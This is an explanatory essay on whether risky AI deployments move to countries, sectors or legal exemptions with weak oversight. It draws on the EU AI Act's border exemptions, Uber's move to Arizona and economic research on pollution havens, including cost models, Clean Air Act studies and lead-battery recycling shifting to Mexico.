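# Will risky AI deployments migrate to the places and legal zones with the least oversight?

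## The question and three ways risky AI can gather where oversight is weak

Governments regulate artificial intelligence unevenly. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses and imposes duties on many more. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, though several states have passed their own laws, and much of the world has few AI rules. As some places tighten their rules, will the riskiest uses of AI collect in the countries, sectors and legal zones where nobody is accountable for them? Economists have asked much the same question about polluting factories for decades, and their measurements are the best available guide to how much of an industry moves when rules get stricter.

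Sometimes the migration is easy to see. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber put self-driving test cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state's motor vehicle department revoked the cars' registrations. The next day Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, whose governor had said they were welcome.

Risky uses can also gather in one place without anything moving. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the Act bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools because of the imbalance of power there. Under this ban, a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy, to take an example from the guidelines. It may use a similar system on its customers to spot a likely robber. A border guard may interview a traveller using software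 that analyses the traveller's words and body language and produces a "credibility indicator". The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a guidance page, lists this tool as "high-risk", which means that the Act permits it subject to duties such as documentation and human supervision. The ban protects the guard, who is at work, from this kind of analysis but doesn't protect the traveller.

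The Commission's page describes people in migration procedures as often "in a particularly vulnerable position" and dependent on what the authorities decide. Such tools are banned at work for a similar reason. The high-risk duties also do not yet apply. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for migration, asylum and border control.

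### What counts as a risky deployment

Deployment means using an AI system on real people, property or decisions, as distinct from developing it. Many warnings about AI companies leaving are about development, such as where a company trains its models, hires its researchers or keeps its headquarters. A company can train a model in one country and deploy it in fifty, so a laboratory's departure is weak evidence of where its products will be used.

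Oversight means outside checks that have consequences, such as binding rules, inspection, disclosure, courts and remedies for those harmed. A company's own ethics board does not count, and an unenforced statute barely counts. This makes oversight hard to measure. A count by University of California, Davis researchers, reported in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, found that Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, 43 between them, while California was not in the top ten. Few people would conclude from this that AI is overseen more closely in Texas than in California. Roughly four in ten of the states' measures set up institutional frameworks instead of regulating anything directly.

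"Risky" covers both local harms and harms that would cross borders wherever they began. Local harms fall on the people directly exposed to a system, such as an asylum seeker whom a faulty score labels a liar or a pedestrian hit by a test car. If the car test moves from California to Arizona, the risk to pedestrians moves with it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the second kind, severe physical harm or the disruption of key social functions "on a global scale", with examples including a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon and one capable of catastrophic cyberattacks. Driving such a model abroad does little to protect a country, because the danger depends on the least careful operator anywhere (a weakest-link risk).

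So a finding that 95 percent of an industry stays put when rules tighten would be reassuring about biased hiring software but not about engineered pathogens.

### Relocation, sorting and exemption

Relocation happens when a difference in rules causes an activity to stop or shrink in a strictly regulated place and start or grow in a laxer one. Uber's trucks are a clear example. This is the form that politicians worry about and newspapers report, because they can name the company and the date it left.

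Sorting is harder to detect, because new activity starts in the laxer place and nothing moves. A founder who picks one country over another before hiring anyone does not appear in the other country's statistics. The AI Act may lead to sorting inside the EU through its regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a national regulator relaxes some rules for a supervised trial. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit differences between the national schemes, and that some sandboxes will attract far more interest than others as a result. This would be a mild case, because a regulator still supervises the trials.

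An exemption frees a category of user, purpose or place from rules that otherwise apply in the same country. Strictly speaking, the ban on emotion reading never covered borders, so lawmakers didn't need to exempt them. But a narrow ban has the same effect as a broad ban with an exemption, so the border guard's credibility tool is still a fair example.

Exemptions can also make systems appear to have migrated when we look only at where the remaining ones are. Suppose a country has 100 emotion-reading systems, 80 in workplaces and 20 at its borders, and a well-enforced ban that exempts borders removes the 80. All the remaining systems are now at the borders, although the border agency has bought no new ones. The risk is more concentrated, but the total has fallen.

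Lawyers use "regulatory arbitrage" to mean arranging an activity so that it falls under the most lenient of several sets of rules. The term fits all of this except the case where a government exempts itself from its own law. Nobody is working around the rules in that case, because the system's user and the rules' author are both part of the government.

### Telling cause from coincidence

A cluster of risky uses in a place with weak oversight does not prove that the weak oversight drew them. Arizona has dry weather and wide, straight roads, which suit self-driving cars regardless of its laws. Border agencies buy tools for screening strangers because that is their job. Causation can also run the other way, because a place that already hosts an industry has a reason to write lenient rules for it. Researchers who study surveillance go to borders and camps to look for it, so the tools there may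 be better documented than those in an insurance office.

Better evidence needs a change in the rules at a known date, a comparison group that the change did not touch, and data from before and after. The analyst then takes the change in the place of interest and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (place of interest after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

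Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, applied this design to initial coin offerings, in which new ventures raise money by selling digital tokens. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the tokens of one such venture, the DAO, were securities, on reasoning that could apply to many others. Europe had no matching clampdown, and EU bodies issued only non-binding warnings. The study counts monthly offerings in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. Because token sales boomed everywhere in 2017 and 2018, the model removes changes common to all regions in each month. After the American ruling, Europe gained about 14 offerings a month relative to the other regions.

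This looks like rules pushing activity across the Atlantic, and it may well be. If so, it would be sorting more than relocation, because these were new offerings. Sharma and colleagues do not claim firm proof of cause, and their caution is justified. The sample of eight regions is very small. Switzerland had published guidance on how it would classify tokens, and Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein wrote whole statutes to attract such ventures, so issuers may have wanted clear rules more than weak ones. The study locates each offering by its registered legal entity where possible, so some of Europe's gain could be in registrations rather than activity. The comparison group also includes North America, so a large enough fall in American offerings would widen Europe's measured lead even if none had moved to Europe.

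Token sales are also about as easy to move as a business can be, since they need no physical plant and hardly any local staff. The amount of relocation found among them is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what is typical of other businesses.

The test needs adapting for exemptions, since there is no second country to watch. One version would count the emotion-reading tools that European border agencies bought before and after the workplace ban took effect in February 2025, and compare them with purchases by agencies in countries without such a ban. A jump in Europe alone would suggest that sellers had turned to the customers they could still legally supply. Flat purchases would mean that the exemption had only allowed existing use to continue.

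### Rival forecasts

Nussbaum (2023), a former intelligence analyst who teaches at the University at Albany, expects in *Offshore* that AI will move offshore as money laundering has. He imagines a firm whose home country forbids it to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda therefore runs the algorithm under licence from an Irish firm. The training data comes from a country with weak privacy law, the data centre is in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Shipowners already register their vessels in Panama and Liberia to escape costly safety and labour rules, and Nussbaum reasons that software owners will find such moves easier because ships are large and trackable. American states could become domestic havens for AI, as Delaware is for incorporation and South Dakota is for trusts.

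Nussbaum concedes that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, and bases the forecast on models becoming smaller and spreading to operators with less at stake. That premise has held up well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running models between November 2022 and October 2024. But the shipping comparison is weaker than it looks, because a ship under a Panamanian flag still has to dock in ports such as Rotterdam, where Dutch inspectors can board it. In the misinformation example, the voters and the party that pays for the service stay where they were, so the party's own courts can still reach it. An offshore address helps most when the operator doesn't need lawful customers.

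People keep predicting that risky AI deployments will move to where oversight is weakest. Tshilidzi Marwala did so in March 2026 in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University essay that compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid the king's tax. The essay gives no example of a developer that has moved to avoid oversight.

Anderljung and colleagues, a large group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, say rule-makers must weigh a drawback they call "regulatory flight". They are uncertain whether regulating the most capable models could backfire by leading companies to move somewhere less demanding. They suggest regulating which models people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based. Users are unlikely to emigrate to use a different chatbot, and companies want to sell to them. The AI Act already works partly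 this way. It applies to foreign companies when they intend their system's output for use in the Union, according to a passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a taxonomy of ways around AI rules.

The remedy suits ordinary commerce but does much less to prevent the catastrophic harms that most worry the same group, because an engineered pathogen can harm people who were never anyone's customers. It also assumes, as they acknowledge, that powerful models will keep needing resources that only a few organisations have. Nussbaum's forecast depends on that assumption turning out to be false.

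Abiri mainly criticizes the fear of losing a race, usually to China, and the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win it. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Part of the argument is that talent and capital will leave, but the evidence people offer for this is often about problems other than regulation. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43 percent of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the submission that reported the survey cited shortages of capital and specialist talent. Anthropic warned the US government that developers might have to relocate overseas, but that warning was about energy supply. Abiri also draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration. China is also less lax than the argument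 assumes. Its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months for a security assessment.

Abiri acknowledges that bad rules impose real costs, citing US banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to the sector's expenses. Some of the counter-evidence is thin. For example, a survey presented as early evidence on AI regulation, in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, was about digital assets. A larger problem is that most of this evidence shows that regulated industries keep innovating. An industry can keep innovating while its few most dangerous activities move elsewhere, and an industry-wide average would not show that they had moved.

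Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who studies migration technology, starts with the people a system is used on. In an interview with Noubel (2023), in *Why do Western governments delegate border control to AI more and more?*, Molnar described borders and refugee camps as places increasingly used to test new technology. The Goethe-Institut's *AI Surveillance* calls the lack of regulation there "deliberate" and connects it to the weaker protections and scarcer resources of people on the move. *Regulating Border Tech Experiments in a Hostile World*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, calls Greece a "sandbox", meaning a place for experiments, without implying that a regulator supervises them. On this view, risky AI gathers inside rich and otherwise strict jurisdictions, wherever the people subjected to it cannot easily complain, so nobody needs to go offshore. It may reach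 everyone else later.

Much of the supporting evidence is testimony. Molnar's report *Technological Testing Grounds* draws on more than 40 conversations with refugees and other people on the move, according to EDRi's *Booklet*, which quotes an Eritrean man in Brussels as saying of border guards, "Their computers hate us too." Such interviews can establish what people go through, but not whether a vendor chose the border because people there had few rights or because the border agency had the budget.

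The forecasts overlap but predict different things. If a large market tightened its rules and AI companies began registering in small permissive states while their customers stayed where they were, that would support Nussbaum's forecast. If the companies instead changed their products to keep selling in the strict market, that would support the remedy proposed by Anderljung and colleagues. Abiri's account implies that companies will often threaten to leave but rarely do so, while the countries they stay in steadily loosen their rules. British ministers have already delayed a comprehensive AI bill for fear of scaring off investment, which fits this account. Molnar's argument would be supported if tools appeared first in camps, detention centres and visa offices, and only later in ordinary policing or at work. Evidence that shops and offices had the same tools years earlier would cast doubt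 on it.

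## How stricter rules change where an activity takes place

Nussbaum and Abiri disagree about how strongly rules push companies to move elsewhere. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) presents a simple economic model of that pressure on polluting industries. In the model, two countries can make the same goods with the same technology. The home country charges more for pollution, and each good comes from whichever country can make it more cheaply.

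Few governments tax pollution this simply, but Levinson and Taylor note that limits on emissions per unit of output work in much the same way. The charge can therefore represent any rule that costs a company more when its activity does more harm. For AI, it would represent the cost of the testing, documentation and human supervision required because a company's system could hurt someone.

### The cost model

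A factory can use all its workers and machines to make goods, or it can divert some of them to cutting pollution. It diverts them until removing one more unit of pollution would cost more than paying the charge. With a convenient assumption about how well pollution control works, pollution then behaves mathematically like an input that the factory buys, alongside labour and capital. The cost of making one unit of the good is

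c = k · τ^α · F^(1−α)

Here τ (tau) is the price of causing one unit of harm, and F is the cost of ordinary inputs such as staff and equipment. The exponent α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harm price in total cost, and k is a constant that depends on the technology. *Trade, Growth and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 2003) uses the same set-up and shows that α equals pollution charges as a share of the value of output. If α is 0.2, a factory pays 20 cents in pollution charges for every dollar of goods it produces.

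A small α also means that reducing harm requires giving up little output. If a factory with no pollution controls gives up 1 percent of its output to install some, its pollution falls by 63 percent at α = 0.01 but by only 5 percent at α = 0.2.

Production stays at home while the home cost is no higher than the foreign cost. With stars for the foreign country, that condition is

k · τ^α · F^(1−α) ≤ k · τ*^α · F*^(1−α)

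The constant k cancels. Collecting the harm prices on the left and the input costs on the right gives

τ/τ* ≤ (F*/F)^((1−α)/α)

The left side is how many times more expensive harm is at home than abroad. The right side is the largest ratio that the home country's cheaper inputs can make up for.

Suppose that harm costs twice as much at home as abroad, and that ordinary inputs cost 15 percent more abroad, perhaps because skilled staff are scarce there. For an activity with α = 0.01, the doubled price of harm raises production costs by 0.7 percent (2^0.01 = 1.007). Moving would avoid that increase but add almost 15 percent to production costs through more expensive inputs, so the activity stays. The right side of the condition is 1.15^99, or about a million, so the activity would move only if harm cost about a million times as much at home as abroad.

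For an activity with α = 0.2, the doubled price raises costs by 15 percent (2^0.2 = 1.149). The increase would be 20 percent if the factory couldn't reduce its pollution, but it responds by polluting less. Ordinary inputs now have a smaller weight, so the more expensive foreign ones add only 12 percent. The right side of the condition is 1.15^4, or about 1.75, which is less than 2, so the activity moves. At these prices, an activity moves if its α is above about 0.17.

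Whether an activity moves therefore depends more on a rule's share of total cost than on its strictness. At α = 0.01, even a hundredfold increase in the price of harm adds less than 5 percent to costs, while at α = 0.2, a doubling is enough to move the activity. Knowing that a country has the world's strictest AI law doesn't help much in predicting whether companies will leave, unless we also know what share of their costs the law accounts for.

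The doubling in the example is realistic. *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) estimates that the implicit price American manufacturers paid for polluting doubled between 1990 and 2008. But an α of 0.2 is too high for factories. American manufacturers behave as if pollution charges made up about 1 percent of their production costs, and the share is below 5 percent even in the dirtiest sectors, such as basic metals. At 5 percent, and with foreign inputs still 15 percent more expensive, the price of polluting at home would have to be about 14 times the price abroad before production left. A prediction that many AI companies will leave therefore needs evidence either that AI rules add a much larger share to their costs or that they have much less to lose by moving.

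They may well have less to lose. If ordinary inputs cost the same in both countries, the right side of the condition is 1 whatever α is, and any extra strictness at home drives the activity out. Activities close to this position are footloose, meaning that little ties them to a place and they can move at low cost. Levinson and Taylor note that some very dirty industries based on natural resources can hardly move, while fairly clean assembly work moves easily. So the most harmful activities are not always the first to leave.

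The model also gives a reason to distrust surveys of compliance costs. If nine of ten equal-sized firms spend 1 percent of their costs on complying with a rule and the tenth spends 20 percent, the average is 2.9 percent. If the rule then drives out the tenth firm, the average drops to 1 percent and the rule appears to have become cheaper. Levinson and Taylor argue that this distortion helped hide the effect of pollution rules in earlier research. A survey of AI companies still operating under a strict law would have the same flaw.

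### Effect and hypothesis

Copeland and Taylor distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The pollution haven effect is that tighter rules shift some polluting production elsewhere, other things equal. The pollution haven hypothesis is that dirty industry as a whole moves from strict countries to lax ones when trade barriers fall. They find strong theoretical support for the effect and weak support for the hypothesis, because many things besides pollution rules determine which countries make which goods.

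In the cost model, the effect can exist even when the hypothesis fails. Suppose 100 factories have α = 0.2 but differ in how much extra they would pay for foreign inputs. Doubling the price of harm drives out the factories whose foreign inputs would cost less than 19 percent more than domestic ones. If only five factories meet that condition, the effect is real, but 95 percent of the industry stays.

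Other advantages can even draw polluting industries to countries with strict pollution rules. Heavy industries such as steel need a lot of capital, and rich countries have both plenty of capital and stricter rules. Copeland and Taylor call this rival account the factor endowments hypothesis. If it is right, freer trade could concentrate polluting production in the countries that regulate it most.

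*Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) breaks the hypothesis into a series of steps. A country's income shapes its rules, the rules raise production costs, the costs alter trade, and trade changes pollution and income, which in turn affect the rules. Several of these steps can fail. For instance, an unenforced rule adds no cost, and a small cost may not alter trade. Stricter rules must therefore affect trade for the hypothesis to hold, but finding such an effect does not establish the hypothesis, and a small measured effect counts against it.

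Researchers now have good evidence that the effect exists. Levinson and Taylor, for example, found that American net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But *International Trade and the Environment*, Cherniwchan and Taylor's (2021) review of 30 years of research, concludes that the size of the effect is still unclear.

The same distinction applies to forecasts about AI. A modest effect would be enough to justify Anderljung and colleagues' worry about regulatory flight. Marwala's forecast is broader and closer to the hypothesis, and a few companies moving would not be enough to establish it.

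The standard model assumes that making a product causes the harm. Taylor mentions earlier work with Copeland on pollution that comes from using a product, as with car exhaust. In that case the prediction reverses, and strict rules on use give a country an advantage in producing the dirty good, because they reduce demand at home and leave local producers with more to sell abroad. This matters more for AI than for steel, because much of the harm from AI comes from use. A country that bans a surveillance tool's use but not its manufacture could keep the developer and export the tool, so risky deployment shifts abroad without any company moving.

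### What the model leaves out

The model compares running costs as if every producer were choosing a location for the first time. An existing company also has to pay once to move, for new premises, licences and staff. If a move costs $5 million and saves $1 million a year, it takes five years to pay off, and a company that expects the foreign country to copy the strict rules within three years will stay put. A new venture has no moving costs. The model therefore describes new companies' choice of location better than existing companies' decisions to move, and a gap in rules too small to make an established company move may still influence where founders start.

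It also leaves out delay. A licence with a small fee can still be burdensome if it takes six months to arrive. That wait matters more for an AI product, which a competitor may overtake in the meantime, than for a cement works that will run for decades.

Liability adds a cost that arises only after something goes wrong. A company with a 1 percent chance of paying $100 million in damages has an expected cost of $1 million, which it can lower by operating where courts are weak. Concern for reputation usually discourages such moves. A hospital might refuse to buy diagnostic software from a company that left the country to avoid safety tests. Reputation matters least to companies whose customers don't care or that can change their names.

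The lesson about compliance's share of total cost does not apply to outright bans. An enforced ban ends the activity at home, whatever advantages the location has in staff or equipment, and even if complying with a milder rule would have cost almost nothing. Whether the activity then reappears abroad depends on its purpose. A supermarket that may not read its cashiers' emotions gains nothing by reading those of cashiers in another country, but an online service with customers around the world can keep operating from elsewhere.

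The model also treats a rule only as a cost. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that well-designed standards can push firms into innovations that offset some of the expense, a claim known as the Porter hypothesis. In its strong form, the savings exceed the cost of complying, and the regulated firm becomes more competitive than before.

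Most economists at the time doubted this, since a firm that could save money by polluting less would presumably do so without being told. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports a reply by the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney, who compared the $102 billion that the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion. Such estimates could miss innovations that resulted from regulation but were not recorded as such, but the gap is very wide. The OECD calls the evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive so far.

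More recent work suggests that environmental regulation might raise productivity in some industries. In *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, Lu and Pless (2025) studied a Chinese regulation from the late 1990s. Regulated firms' productivity, relative to that of unregulated firms, rose by an average of 5 percent in less polluting industries and did not change in more polluting ones. Some of the gain came from firms closing.

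This pattern fits the cost model. An innovation has to cut costs by only 0.7 percent to offset a doubling in the price of harm when α = 0.01, but by 13 percent when α = 0.2. Innovation is most likely to offset a rule's cost where the rule was unlikely to make firms leave anyway. If foreign competitors can copy the innovation, costs fall in both countries and the incentive to move remains.

### The choice facing an AI deployer

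With these additions, a company that deploys AI has a reason to move when

compliance cost saved + cost of delay avoided > profit on sales lost + cost of moving

All four amounts should cover the same period. They can include reduced liability as a saving and damage to reputation as lost sales. The figures below are invented and show millions of dollars over three years.

| Invented case | Compliance saved | Delay avoided | Profit on sales lost | Cost of moving | Result |
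|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software, where the law covers everything sold in the country | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 | Stays |
| The same software, where the law covers only companies based in the country | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Moves |
| Street trial of delivery robots with no customers yet | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Moves |

The software company faces the same burden in both of its rows, but it stays only in the row where the law would still apply to it if it left. Anderljung and colleagues proposed this remedy. The robot trial would lose no customers by moving, and it would mainly save time. Uber's test cars in San Francisco were in a similar position.

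In the factory model, the charge rises with output, so it is the same share of costs for large and small producers. But much of the work that AI rules require, such as writing documentation, costs about the same however many customers a system has. A hypothetical compliance bill of $200,000 a year would be 20 percent of costs for a company that spends $1 million and 0.2 percent for one that spends $100 million. Small companies therefore have more reason to leave or to start elsewhere, unless the law exempts them.

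The inequality doesn't measure the harm the system does to other people. In the factory model, the dirtiest producers have the strongest reason to leave because they pay for each unit of pollution. An AI law that required identical paperwork for every hiring tool would put the most pressure on the companies with the thinnest profits, whether or not their tools were the most biased. Rules influence where risky AI in particular is deployed only to the extent that riskier systems cost more to make compliant.

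Unlike a company, a border agency has no sales to lose and cannot relocate, because it has to work at the border. Its easiest way to avoid an inconvenient rule is to ask its own government for an exemption.

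## What happened to polluting factories

By the early 1990s economists had looked for the pollution haven effect many times and found little sign of it. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed more than a hundred studies and found only weak evidence that industry was fleeing to developing countries. Some effect on trade had seemed likely, because complying with federal environmental rules was costing the United States more than $125 billion a year, about 2.1 percent of national output.

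In one study in the review, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger examined US imports from Mexico in 1987. They found that an industry's pollution-control costs in the United States made no detectable difference to how much was imported, but how much labour the industry used mattered a great deal. James Tobey compared 23 countries and found that the strictness of a country's environmental rules did not help predict its net exports in any of five polluting industries, including steel and paper.

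Some factories did move. Jaffe and colleagues mention in a footnote a government survey suggesting that a number of furniture makers had left California for Mexico after the state tightened its limits on paints and solvents. This doesn't contradict the averages, because a few furniture factories are too small a part of American trade to show up in them.

### Why the early studies missed the effect

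Many of the early studies were cross-sections, which compare different industries or countries at one point in time. These comparisons can mislead when industries differ in unmeasured ways. Levinson and Taylor give an example from American trade between 1977 and 1986. The 20 industries with the lowest pollution-control costs spent 0.12 percent of their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials) on pollution control, while the 20 with the highest costs spent 4.8 percent. Net imports from Canada were higher in the high-cost group, and net imports from Mexico were, if anything, higher in the low-cost group. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that polluting production went to Canada, where rules were strict, rather than to Mexico, where they were lax.

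A likelier explanation is that Canada has forests and ores, which feed dirty industries such as pulp and metals, while Mexico has cheap labour, which suits cleaner assembly work. Canada's net pulp sales to the United States equalled 45 percent of American pulp mills' own shipments. Advantages like these change slowly, so an analyst can remove most of their influence by tracking the same industries over several years (panel data) and looking only at changes. Canada had its forests in both 1977 and 1986, so they can't easily explain why imports grew faster in one industry than in another over those years.

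When Levinson and Taylor did this for about 130 industries, they found that a 1 percent rise in an industry's pollution-control costs went with a rise in net imports of 0.2 percent from Mexico and 0.4 percent from Canada.

Panel data do not remove the distortion described in the previous section, in which a rule looks cheaper once the dirtiest producers have left. To correct for it, Levinson and Taylor used instruments, which are variables that affect how strict the rules on an industry become but have no other connection with its trade. They based these on geography, because American states set much of environmental policy and industries cluster in different states. For each industry, they estimated how much pollution other industries emitted in its home states and how much people there earned. Heavier pollution or richer residents should push a state towards stricter rules, and neither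 should depend on how the industry's Mexican competitors are doing. With these instruments, the estimates rose to 0.4 percent for Mexico and 0.6 percent for Canada.

By the larger estimates, rising pollution costs added $14 million to the average industry's net imports from Mexico and $79 million to its net imports from Canada. Two-way trade grew by $154 million and $601 million over the same period, so pollution rules account for roughly a tenth of the growth.

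Levinson and Taylor acknowledge that their instruments failed a standard statistical test of validity. Pollution-control costs also grew more slowly in industries whose home states were getting richer fastest, which is the opposite of what the reasoning behind the instruments implies. Levinson and Taylor suggest that national rules may have forced the less strict states to catch up. The effect had the same direction in every variation they tried, so it is probably real, but its size could well be closer to the panel estimates.

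The response was also at least as large for Canada as for Mexico, even though Canada's rules were much closer to America's. Strict rules can push production out of a country without sending it to the country with the weakest rules.

### Why the dirtiest industries often stay

Ederington, Levinson and Minier (*Footloose and Pollution-Free*, 2003) divided American manufacturing more finely, into 382 industries, and followed them from 1978 to 1992. Averaged over all industries and trading partners, a 20 percent rise in pollution-control costs went with a rise of less than 1 percent in net imports, too small to distinguish from zero. They suspected this average combined industries that could move with industries that couldn't.

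They measured how immobile each industry was by its shipping costs, its investment in buildings relative to its sales, and how closely its firms clustered together. When pollution costs rose by one percentage point relative to the cost of materials, net imports as a share of American shipments rose by 1.5 percentage points in an industry that was fairly mobile on all three measures, and by 0.2 points in a fairly immobile one. In percentage terms, the mobile industry was about eight times as responsive.

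Cement is an example of an immobile industry because its plants are expensive and it costs a lot to ship. It also pollutes heavily. The cost model in the previous section implies that a dirty industry should move sooner than a clean one if both are free to move. But Ederington and colleagues found that industries with high pollution costs responded less, if anything, than other industries to further increases in those costs. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for mobility, which suggests that the dirtier industries stayed because they were harder to move.

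The same study gives some support to the idea that production goes to laxer countries. American pollution costs had a clear effect on trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and no detectable effect on trade with its members. This is hard to reconcile with Levinson and Taylor's result for Canada, which is a member. When Ederington and colleagues sorted countries by a ranking of environmental strictness instead of OECD membership, the effect for the lax group shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Poorer countries tend to have lower wages as well as laxer rules, so the OECD result may partly reflect cheap labour.

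### Strict and lax counties in one country

The US Clean Air Act lets researchers study the effect of rules within a single country. After Congress strengthened the act in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency classified every county each year by whether its air met national limits for four pollutants. In a county that exceeded a limit, factories emitting that pollutant faced tougher rules. Any large investment had to include state-of-the-art pollution controls. From 1977, any investment that added emissions also required a larger cut elsewhere in the county. Factories that did not emit the pollutant were exempt.

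*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) used 1.75 million records of individual plants from 1967 to 1987. Because the rules applied only to some plants in each county, Greenstone could compare polluting and non-polluting plants in the same place, which removes the effect of a local recession. Many counties also switched between strict and lax rules, so the same plant appears under both.

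Over the first 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the lax counties, along with $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output. The job losses equal 3.4 percent of all manufacturing employment. These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for jobs runs from about 118,000 to 1,065,000, and the intervals for capital and output include zero.

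The estimates also partly count the same activity twice. Suppose a strict county and a lax county each have 100 jobs in a polluting industry, and 10 move from the strict county to the lax one. The country has lost no jobs and the strict county has lost 10, but the gap between the counties is now 20. Greenstone notes that the estimates would be twice the true local loss if all the activity that left strict counties went to lax ones, but doubts that it all did. Counties often changed status, so a company that moved to a lax one might soon face the strict rules again, and industries such as steel and paper have too much money invested in their plants to move cheaply. Part of the loss was also slower growth at plants that stayed open under the strict rules.

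Any comparison of strict and lax places can have this flaw. If a study finds that AI trials fell by 20 in strict American states relative to lax ones, as few as 10 may have moved.

In *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, Becker and Henderson (2000) report that the stricter rules reduced openings of polluting plants by 26 to 45 percent. Some of this is probably double counting too, because a plant that opens in a lax county instead of a strict one lowers the strict county's total and raises the lax county's. The rules were also tougher on big plants, and the affected industries shifted towards small firms with a single plant, which could avoid the heaviest regulation without moving. Large plants that predated the rules were "grandfathered", meaning they kept easier terms. Becker and Henderson conclude that both the small new plants and the protected old ones made pollution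 worse.

Moving between counties is among the easiest relocations for a company, because the company keeps its currency, its legal system and most of its customers, and may even keep its workers. The same gap in rules between countries would probably cause less activity to move.

### Investment abroad

Greenstone could not tell how much of the lost production left the country. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the same Clean Air Act rules led heavily regulated American multinationals to increase their output abroad by 9 percent and their foreign assets by 5.3 percent. The extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries, where rules were likely to be weakest.

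Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026) cover far more countries in *Environmental regulation and FDI*. They analysed 79,696 foreign investments in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018, separating purchases of existing companies from the building of new plants. They measured strictness using a survey of business executives about how strict their country's environmental rules are and how consistently officials enforce them.

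Overall, environmental rules had no detectable effect on the number of investments. When a country's rules became 10 percent stricter on this measure, its companies made about 3 percent more foreign acquisitions but did not build significantly more plants. The effect was much larger for dirty industries in rich countries investing in poorer ones, with acquisitions rising by about 16 percent and new plants by about 7.5 percent. For the United States, this would mean roughly six more acquisitions and five more new plants a year.

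Carril-Caccia and colleagues suggest that companies can escape strict regulation faster by buying a factory abroad than by building one, and that the buyer may inherit the factory's grandfathered terms. But an acquired factory already exists, so pollution moves only if the new owner expands it or closes one at home. The study counts deals without regard to their size, so it can't show whether pollution moved. It also tests so many combinations of industry, country group and type of investment that a few would look significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the strong result for acquisitions in dirty industries, but the result for new plants is much weaker.

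Lax rules did little to attract factories. Companies in polluting industries moved from strict rich countries to poorer ones, but showed no clear preference for the poorer countries with the laxest rules. Companies in clean industries built more plants where rules were stricter. Strict countries may also be better-run places to do business, so the study controls for income and the rule of law to try to account for this.

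Other research suggests instead that environmental rules affect new plants more than acquisitions. *A meta-analysis of FDI and environmental regulations* (Rezza, 2015) combined earlier studies and found that those defining foreign investment as new plants were more likely to support the pollution haven hypothesis. A study of German companies likewise found that strict rules abroad deterred them from building polluting plants there but had much less effect on acquisitions. The two sets of results may be compatible. A host country's latest standards matter most to a company that is building, because new plants have to meet them, but a company that wants to escape new rules at home quickly may prefer to buy an existing plant.

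### Battery recycling

In 2020 the World Bank's *World Development Report* said that strict environmental regulation had not led to large relocations to countries with laxer rules. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen offer a counterexample in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

Recyclers break up old car batteries and melt down the lead, most of which goes into new batteries. About 90 percent of refined lead in the United States comes from this recycling. The process can release lead into the air, and lead is especially harmful to fetuses and young children. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

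Airborne lead near the affected American plants fell by 44 percent relative to levels near plants that already met the new limit. Exports of used batteries to Mexico, which had been roughly flat since 2005, began to climb within months and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 percent in the previous five years. Over the same two periods, average growth in Mexico's other basic-metal industries fell from 78 percent to minus 2 percent, so a general boom can't explain the recycling plants' growth.

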